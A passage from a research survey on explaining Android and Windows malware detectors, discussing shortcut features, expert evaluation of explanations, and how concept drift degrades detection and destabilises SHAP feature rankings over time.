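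Even a high score would not rule out the mistake about getDeviceId. Collecting device identifiers is a documented malicious behaviour, and an app with that call may really do it, but the contribution can still come from the ages of the training apps. To rule this out, researchers need test files in which the suspected shortcut no longer coincides with malice, as in Liu and colleagues' swap. A second such test uses benign files with the same suspicious features. The retrained Drebin failed it by flagging most of Song and colleagues' permission-heavy benign apps. Researchers can run either test without contributions, but contributions help them decide which shortcut to test for.

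Finding out whether explanations help their readers requires a study with those readers. Alharbi and Syed plan to have experts rate their system's output if they get ethics approval, and otherwise to check it against a list of requirements. Ratings would show whether experts find the explanations clear. To learn whether experts decide better with them, researchers would have to compare the experts' verdicts with and without the contributions, including on files that the detector gets wrong.

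### Contributions as malware changes

All of these findings describe a detector at one moment. As malware changes, new files differ from the training data, a mismatch researchers call concept drift. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) attributes this drift mainly to changes within families: new functions, new ways of hiding code, and adaptation to new environments.

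Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, assembled just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025 (without 2015) to study it. They trained detectors on Drebin-style features from 2013 and 2014 and measured average F1 scores on apps from that period and later ones:

| Detector | 2013–2014 | 2016–2017 | 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| LightGBM | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
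| XGBoost | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.43 |

Nearly all of the loss is missed malware. LightGBM missed 64% of it in the last period, while its false alarms stayed below 2%.

Explanations of these misses leave out any string that no training app contains. The SVM's penalty on large weights keeps such a string's weight at 0, and no tree can split on it. A new trojan's most revealing strings may therefore all have contributions of 0, so the analyst sees only the familiar part of the app, which made it look benign.

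Haque and colleagues also examined how explanations change from month to month. They calculated SHAP values for 100 apps per month and compared the 100 most important features of consecutive months. The Jaccard distance between the lists, which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with nothing in common, stayed near 0.9, so consecutive months shared only about 18 of their top 100 features. On an older Android dataset covering 2013 to 2018, the lists were more stable and became more so over time. Haque and colleagues attribute the difference to changes in how the model classifies apps.

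Causes other than drift could produce much of the difference between the months' lists. The detector was a neural network, and the values came from the sampled version of SHAP, whose lists varied widely between runs in Warnecke and colleagues' tests. Haque and colleagues repeated each month's run five times, which should reduce this noise. Each month also had its own 100 test apps and 100 background apps. If Haque and colleagues explained the same trained network throughout, the lists could differ only because of the apps, the background and the sampling. Comparing two random samples from the same month would show how much the lists vary without drift, and only a larger distance between months would be evidence of change.

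An exact method would remove the sampling noise. With a linear SVM and a fixed background, a given string's contribution changes only when someone retrains the detector, so any change in the monthly averages between retrainings must come from the apps.

Changes in the data can also be tracked without a detector, using only feature values and labels. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) tests whether each feature significantly associated with malware or with benign files in the training data keeps that association in the next batch, a month later for Windows files and a quarter later for Android apps. This test complements contributions because, if an alarm depends mainly on features whose association has since disappeared or reversed, the explanation may be accurate and the alarm still out of date.

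Another approach replaces contributions with rules. *Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis* (2026) learns sets of rules for a family at different stages and measures how similar the sets are. On six families, it detected drift with an accuracy of 92.08%. Comparing the rules can show an analyst which conditions changed, while average contributions show only that some features gained or lost importance.

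Alharbi and Syed plan to test exact contributions over time by comparing explanations from the first and last of EMBER2024's twelve test weeks, using TreeSHAP for the boosted trees. Their measures include how quickly the score falls as the top features are deleted and how stable the top features are when the model is retrained with a different random seed. The detector stays the same between the two weeks, so the comparison avoids one of the ambiguities in the monthly SHAP lists. But twelve weeks may be too short to show much, because Joyce and colleagues found that boosted trees on these features withstand several weeks of drift.
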